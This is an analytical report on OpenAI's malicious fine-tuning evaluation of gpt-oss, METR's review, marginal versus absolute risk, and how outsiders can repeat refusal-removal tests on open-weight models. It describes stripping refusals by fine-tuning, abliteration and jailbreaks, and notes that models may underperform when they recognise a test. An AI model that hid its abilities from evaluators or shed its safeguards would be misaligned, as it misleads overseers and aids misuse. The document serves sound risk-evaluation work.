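Refusals explain much of the difference between the two subjects. The score is *s* = *c*(1 − *r*), where *c* is the model's ability and *r* is its refusal rate. On the Gryphon questions, *r* was close to 1, so the released model scored about zero regardless of its ability. On the cybersecurity tests, gpt-oss treated hacking competition problems, which do not look like crimes, as ordinary puzzles. It never refused, so *r* was zero and the score already reflected what the model could do with those tools.

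Web browsing also helped in biology, where the model could look up facts, but it was of little use for hacking. Even after training with the browser, the model did not try to use it in 74% of cases, and browsing produced helpful information in only 4%.

Most of the model's hacking failures came from poor general skills. It misjudged time limits, gave up on promising approaches and ignored hints. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks before release, so a little more training on hacking was unlikely to fix these problems.

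Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which uses gpt-oss-120b as a comparison model, describes "soft refusals" on hacking challenges, in which the model outlined a strategy but did not carry it out. Such refusals probably lowered gpt-oss's score only slightly in OpenAI's tests, because training that rewarded it for solving such challenges barely raised its score.

### What the outside reviewers could check

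OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods before the release. The reviewers received a draft of the study, details of the training data and results from o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had already maliciously fine-tuned with the same method.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR made 17 of them, under rules that limited it to changes OpenAI could make within 14 business days. On METR's advice, OpenAI added the training data on protocol errors and corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' performance. It declined to use better agent software in all the evaluations because it expected little further gain.

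METR was least satisfied with how OpenAI decides whether a model has reached the High threshold. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but would not tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them. OpenAI lists the recommendation on this issue among those it implemented, but METR considers it only partly addressed.

The missing criteria weaken the argument that gpt-oss was below High. That argument relies partly on gpt-oss being generally less capable than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. But METR reports that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four earlier biology evaluations, with ProtocolQA the exception. Without OpenAI's criteria, readers cannot tell how close o3 was to the threshold. The tuned model's failure to match experts on either protocol test is better evidence because it does not depend on how OpenAI classified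 o3.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison of the threshold criteria in the draft and final versions of the study, saying that drafts are confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change.

### The limits of the study

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated what gpt-oss can do. Their training sets were small and left out important skills, such as exploiting previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools, although other researchers have had better results with software that splits a task among several agents. They also did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training, which might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning could not.

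The comparison with other open-weight models has the opposite bias. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking. They tested these models mostly without a browser and used jailbreaks to get past refusals on the Gryphon questions. The other models would probably have scored higher with equal treatment, so the study is more likely to overstate gpt-oss's lead than to understate it.

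Some scores have confidence intervals several points wide, so close comparisons are unreliable, and testing a near-final snapshot adds a little more uncertainty. Most of the tests are harmless substitutes for the dangerous task. None measures how easy a model is to fine-tune or how often it makes things up, and either could matter to an attacker choosing between two models with similar scores.

### Marginal and absolute risk

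The marginal risk of a release is the amount it adds to the risk that already exists:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Absolute risk is the total risk from what people can do with the model, whether or not they could do the same with another. If two equally dangerous models come out a week apart, the second may add almost no marginal risk, but its absolute risk is as high as the first's.

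Marginal risk was a large part of OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss, because withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can download an equally good one. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Kimi K2 was comparable on tacit knowledge, and all three open-weight models were within the margin of error on the Gryphon questions. On TroubleshootingBench, however, both the original and the tuned gpt-oss did significantly better than their open-weight competitors. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing what open models could do.

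They also warned developers not to rely on marginal risk alone, because many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose a model that scores 80 on some test is dangerous, and the best open-weight model scores 60. Five developers then release models that score 64, 68, 72, 76 and 80. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only four points, but the last model is dangerous and anyone can download it.

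Comparing a new model with existing ones also lets the least careful developer set the baseline. If one company releases a dangerous model without testing it, the next can argue that its own model adds no further risk. A limit on absolute risk would not change because of another company's release.

Wallace and colleagues changed the last sentence of the abstract for the version that appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The original sentence says that the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The new one says that the results led the researchers to believe that the "net new harm" was limited, which is a claim only about marginal risk.

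*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, treats equal benchmark scores as just one input to a release decision. Reviewers should also ask who would gain from the release, what else those people could use, and which defences could be ready in time. Two models with the same score can differ in marginal risk if one is much cheaper to run or reaches people who had no good alternative.

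### How the comparison has aged

OpenAI's conclusion about the marginal risk of gpt-oss is probably better supported now than it was in 2025, because attackers have better models to choose from. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes Kimi K3, a successor to one of the models in the study. Its developer, Moonshot, says that Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Moonshot is describing its own product, but if the claim is even roughly true, an attacker would have little reason to start from gpt-oss.

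The estimate of what gpt-oss itself could do may now be too low, because attackers can use newer agent software and training examples from stronger models, neither of which OpenAI had in 2025.

The absolute risk from open-weight models has grown. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites an estimate that open-weight models are six months to a year behind closed ones. OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, so by that estimate, open-weight models of similar general ability would have appeared between January and July 2026. They might still be weaker in biology, but Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models could reach the High threshold if progress continued.

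Evidence from 2026 is consistent with this. In *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), published by the research organisation RAND, the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says her team there tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. Removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. She cautions that getting information from a model is only one small step towards a biological attack, since an attacker would still have to obtain materials and then make and release the agent.

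*Who Does Withholding Delay?* cites July 2026 AISI findings that suggest a smaller gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity. Some open-weight models also had much lower advertised prices. AISI acknowledges that the evidence from longer attack exercises is thin because it comes from only a handful of simulated networks.

A developer could therefore repeat OpenAI's comparison in 2026, find that its new model adds nothing to what open models can already do, and still release something dangerous. To rule that out, the developer would have to compare the model with a fixed limit. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models, and argues that their margin of safety has to be set differently from that of closed models.

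### Whether later developers ran similar tests

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, used a similar approach for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) lists a fine-tuning study to elicit worst-case capabilities, alongside internal evaluations and tests by four outside organisations. One of these, FAR.AI, tried to elicit dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons work. Thinking Machines Lab concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

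Thinking Machines Lab calls it "important but not sufficient" to find that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities. It therefore also considered whether Inkling's image and audio handling, accessibility, or ease of customisation would make harmful abilities easier to use. These sensible additions cover some of what Wallace and colleagues' scores left out. But they still concern what Inkling adds to existing models, so they do not address the warning about many small steps.

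Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning on Code World Model, its 32-billion-parameter coding model. In its May 2026 report, Meta justifies this by assuming that a malicious user is not an expert in developing language models, but says it intends to explore the method in future evaluations. The assumption is hard to defend for an open-weight model, because a single expert could retrain the model and share the result with everyone else.

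Code World Model did about as well as the comparison models or worse, and Meta released it, saying it added no significant risk. It solved 10 of 40 public hacking challenges within ten attempts each, compared with 11 for gpt-oss-120b. None of the four models broke into any of ten practice machines. These low scores make the missing fine-tuning less worrying here, although Meta gave the models only basic tools. Skipping the fine-tuning would be much riskier with a more capable model.

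The baseline for judging a release can also change from one release to the next. OpenAI defended the release of gpt-oss partly by comparing it with models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and Meta then used gpt-oss as part of the baseline for its own release.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index records no worst-case tests like OpenAI's by DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai or Mistral. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists tests that cover deliberate retraining for harm as a priority, a year after OpenAI published a detailed example.

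## How others can repeat the test on released weights

When the developer of an open-weight model publishes no worst-case test, or publishes one that others doubt, outsiders can run their own. They need computing power, skill and a secure place to keep the resulting model.

### The check in six steps

1. State the claim exactly, and decide beforehand what result would contradict it. Nobody can test "gpt-oss is safe", but a group can test "fine-tuned gpt-oss scores below the median expert on ProtocolQA". METR would ideally have developers publish their risk thresholds and leave them unchanged from one model to the next. Failing that, it suggests that they share any changes with the public or outside reviewers before the evaluation.

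2. Identify the weights, and check that they run properly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a good model for this step. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, in the compressed form that Z.ai itself seems to serve. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, on science and maths questions, to rule out errors in its setup.

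3. Make a variant without refusals, or get one that somebody else has made. A ready-made variant saves work, but its maker may have damaged the model or taught it something new. The group should record the variant's fingerprint and restrict access to it.

4. Measure refusals and general ability in both the released model and the variant. The refusal questions should come from the same subject as the dangerous capability evaluation. METR asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability, and anyone repeating the test should do the same.

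5. Run the original evaluation on both versions, with the same prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing budget and grader. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. It also tends to get lower scores than other evaluators on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and budgets.

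6. Compare the scores, with an error margin on each.

If an outside group with a modest budget gets gpt-oss to score above the experts on ProtocolQA, it refutes the claim that a better-funded attacker could not. A lower score is weaker evidence, because a more skilled group might still succeed.

Two testers can also get matching scores that are both wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model that performs below its ability whenever it recognises a test could get the same low score from every tester.

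Access to the weights offers a partial remedy, because researchers can study the model's internal activity as well as its answers. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) includes this in its test design for specialised biology models. It assumes that attackers might use a model to create viral sequences or predict which ones are most harmful, either by fine-tuning it on public data or by extracting predictions directly from its internal activity. A similar check on a language model might find that it had represented the correct answer internally despite writing a wrong one.

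### Which parts of the gpt-oss study outsiders can repeat

Anyone can download gpt-oss-120b, measure how often it refuses, check whether further training removes the refusals, and run public benchmarks before and after that training. They can't examine the versions that OpenAI tuned for biology and cybersecurity, because the company is not releasing them, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

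An outside group would therefore have to train its own version, without OpenAI's internal reinforcement learning software and with only some of the data. Wallace and colleagues list several public datasets in their biology training, including parts of GPQA and WMDP. They also used private datasets on organic chemistry and tacit knowledge, and browsing data from OpenAI's Deep Research product. An outside group would also start from a slightly different model, because Wallace and colleagues used a near-final snapshot.

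The tests themselves vary in how easy they are to get.

| Test in the gpt-oss study | What outsiders can use |
|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | The public questions, which OpenAI changed to a short-answer format |
| SecureBio's virology and human pathogen tests | Later versions, which at least one other developer has run |
| TroubleshootingBench | Apparently nothing beyond OpenAI's description |
| Gryphon Free Response and the tacit-knowledge test | Descriptions of tests that OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific |
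| Hacking competition challenges | Public challenges, although an exact repeat needs OpenAI's selection |
| Cyber ranges | Short descriptions of the five simulated networks |

Outsiders probably can't get some of the tests, including the two most important to OpenAI's biology findings, the Gryphon questions and TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI has good reasons to keep both private. The Gryphon questions concern biological attacks, and TroubleshootingBench would lose much of its value if its protocols appeared online and ended up in future models' training data. But OpenAI could share both with a government institute.

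ProtocolQA is probably the best place for an independent group to start. The group would have to copy OpenAI's short-answer format and its grader, a prompted version of GPT-4o. If the model can browse, the group would also have to block the websites that contain the original protocols, as OpenAI did.

The SecureBio tests have changed since 2025. Wallace and colleagues used 101 text-only virology questions, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 release with 107. It also describes a new release of the human pathogen test, with 100 questions. Scores on the new questions are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. Instead, a group could run the released gpt-oss, its own tuned version and DeepSeek R1-0528 on the new questions, then check whether the gaps between the models resemble those in OpenAI's study.

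No independent group appears to have repeated OpenAI's biology result. SecureBio tested the version OpenAI had tuned, which checked the scores but not whether someone else's training would have raised them further. METR reviewed the method, the data and transcripts from an earlier model. The study's acceptance at ICLR means reviewers judged the paper, not that they reran the experiment.

Repeating the full test could cost as much as the attack it imitates, which OpenAI estimated at up to seven figures for computing alone. A cheaper attempt is still useful, because a tuned model that beat the experts after $20,000 of training would be more alarming than one that needed $2 million.

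### How much a 52-question test can settle

A repeat of TroubleshootingBench would detect only large disagreements, even with OpenAI's own questions. OpenAI collected more than 100 laboratory protocols, kept 52 and wrote three questions for each. It then scored models and experts on one question per protocol, or 52 questions in total.

The usual approximation for the 95% margin on a score *p* from *n* questions is:

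margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a score of 50% on 52 questions, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/52), or about plus or minus 14 percentage points. The model's true accuracy on questions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%.

If OpenAI reported 50% and an outside group got 55%, the gap would amount to fewer than three of the test's 52 questions, which is too small to show a real difference. If the two groups had used different sets of 52 questions, the margin of error on the difference between their scores would be about 19 points.

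Using the same questions makes the comparison more sensitive, because the groups can ignore every question on which their models both succeeded or both failed. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that succeeded on any remaining question. The chance that the same model succeeded on all *k* of these questions is 2 × 0.5^*k*, which first falls below 5% when *k* is six. Six questions out of 52 is 11.5 percentage points, so after a single run each, a five-point gap could not be statistically significant even if the same model succeeded on every question where the results differed.

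Running the test many times would reduce the error caused by randomness in a model's answers. With 20 runs each, that randomness would add a margin of at most about four points to the difference. The groups could then establish that a five-point gap on these 52 questions was real, but not whether it would hold for other protocols.

A margin of error of five points on a single score requires about 385 questions. Using all 156 of OpenAI's questions would reduce the margin to about eight points at best, and it would be wider if a model that understands a protocol tends to get all three of its questions right.

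The expert baseline is uncertain too. OpenAI tested 12 experts and used the 80th percentile. With so few people, that figure depends mainly on the third- and fourth-highest scores, so testing 12 other experts could have moved the 36.4% baseline by several points. A small test can still detect a large effect, such as a 50-point jump when the refusals are gone.

### Tests of altered models

Bowen and colleagues carried out most of these steps in early 2025 on the five Llama 3 models they fine-tuned to comply. Refusals fell sharply, while the multiple-choice chemistry scores moved by no more than two points, well within the margin of error for about 400 questions.

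The results on the 39 dangerous chemistry requests are much less certain. Three of the altered models each refused only three requests (8%), with a 95% interval of about 2% to 21%.

Accuracy on the same requests did not clearly rise when the refusals disappeared. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 15% to 23%, but the 1-billion-parameter model fell from 15% to 5%. Grading errors explain part of this inconsistency. The automatic grader marked 18% of the original Llama 3.2 3B's answers correct, even though the model refused 84% of the requests and so could have answered at most 16% correctly. Anyone repeating this experiment should have chemists grade at least a sample of the answers.

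Outsiders could repeat most of the test. The Llama weights, HellaSwag, AdvBench and WMDP are all public, and Bowen and colleagues ran the multiple-choice tests with open-source software. Their training data is private, so another group would produce slightly different helpful-only models. Agreement between the groups would then be more convincing, because it could not come from a quirk of one dataset.

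More recent evidence confirms that refusals are easy to remove. In July 2026, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, published results from a pilot benchmark on terrorist misuse. It found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on abliterated open-weight models. This is strong evidence that these models will answer questions about an attack, but most of their answers may be poor. Estimating the worst case would also require grading the answers for correctness.

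### Tests of models as released

Government testers have published detailed results on recent open-weight models with their refusals intact. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI states that it did not test any version with the trained safeguards removed. It turned off the filters on the closed models it used for comparison, but every model kept its trained refusals. This makes the comparison fair, but the results do not estimate the worst case for any of the models.

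On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2%, with margins of error of about one point each. GLM-5.2 also solved 39.3% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, compared with 48.4% for Opus 4.8 and 70.5% for GPT-5.5.

Removing GLM-5.2's refusals would probably have changed the ExploitBench score very little. CAISI checked ten of the tasks for refusals and found none. The model did refuse most of a separate set of 30 openly malicious requests, so its refusals seem to depend heavily on how a user describes the task.

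Testing an altered version of GLM-5.2 would have been more useful to CAISI in biology. The model answered sensitive biological questions more often than the US models, but CAISI graded the answers only for compliance and detail, not accuracy. Publicly known jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since they cover only prompting and anyone running the weights could remove the refusals.

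The results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 also come from an unaltered model. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it jointly in July, before its weights were public. It scored 32% on ExploitBench but never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models achieved it on about 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals are unlikely to explain why it did worse than those models.

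The two institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%, so the average number of steps is more informative.

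The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, 2.6 points higher than CAISI had reported two weeks earlier. Since two official tests of the same public weights differed by that much, an outside group should not treat a similar gap between its own score and a developer's as evidence that the developer misreported.

Meta independently ran hacking tests on the released gpt-oss model, but it used different challenges and did no malicious fine-tuning, so it did not repeat OpenAI's study.

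### What open models can show about closed ones

Experiments on open models can improve estimates of how much a closed model's score would rise without refusals. An outsider can measure how often a closed model refuses and how well it does on the tasks it attempts, but not how well it would do on the tasks it refuses. Researchers can measure this last quantity for an open model.

Suppose an open model refuses 60 of 100 tasks and succeeds at 20 of the other 40. Leaving out the refused tasks would give an estimated ability of 50%. When researchers remove the refusals, the model succeeds at only 15 of the 60 tasks it used to refuse, so its actual score is 35%. If several open models showed the same pattern, 35% would also be a better guess than 50% for a closed model with similar results, though the closed model's developer may have trained it to refuse different things.

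The comparison works best when the models have similar abilities, and CAISI's assessments can help researchers find a match. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026, and that GLM-5.2 had similar cyber capabilities to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Researchers could remove GLM-5.2's refusals to see roughly what a model at that level can do.

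If the altered GLM-5.2 did far better on a public hacking test than Anthropic's helpful-only versions of Opus 4.6 had, that would be a reason to ask how hard Anthropic had tried. It would not show that Anthropic had tried too little, because models that match overall can have different strengths. For example, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software engineering test.

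Experiments on GLM-5.2 can't establish whether Anthropic made a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, how often that version refused or which results the company left out. But open models show that helpful-only versions are practical to make, so a developer can't easily excuse a missing test as too difficult.

### Whether the check is worth the cost

Attackers can remove a model's safeguards by following the same steps researchers use to test it, and nobody can recall the weights once they are public. Researchers who publish their altered versions save attackers that work. OpenAI avoided this by describing its training only in general terms and keeping the tuned weights private.

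Supporters of open release can reply that it exposes false assurances, such as a developer's claim to have removed dangerous knowledge from a model. In their unlearning experiments, Che and colleagues showed that such a claim can appear true under prompt attacks but prove false once someone tampers with the weights.

Letting outsiders repeat the test on released weights is a real benefit, but for a dangerous model it comes too late. A developer can strengthen a closed model's safeguards the same day outsiders find them weak, but outsiders who discover that an open-weight model can help a novice make a weapon can only warn people. The argument for release is much stronger for a model well below the danger level, where mistakes do little harm and researchers can learn which assurances to distrust before a more capable model arrives.

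Developers could get most of the benefit by letting outsiders test the weights before publishing them. Moonshot began serving Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to release the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on July 23, but Moonshot's hosting setup limited which tests they could run. AISI planned to run its broader set of cyber tests once the weights were public, when a bad result could no longer stop the release. Eleven days is too short for a study like OpenAI's, but it would have been enough to test a version with the refusals removed if Moonshot had supplied one.
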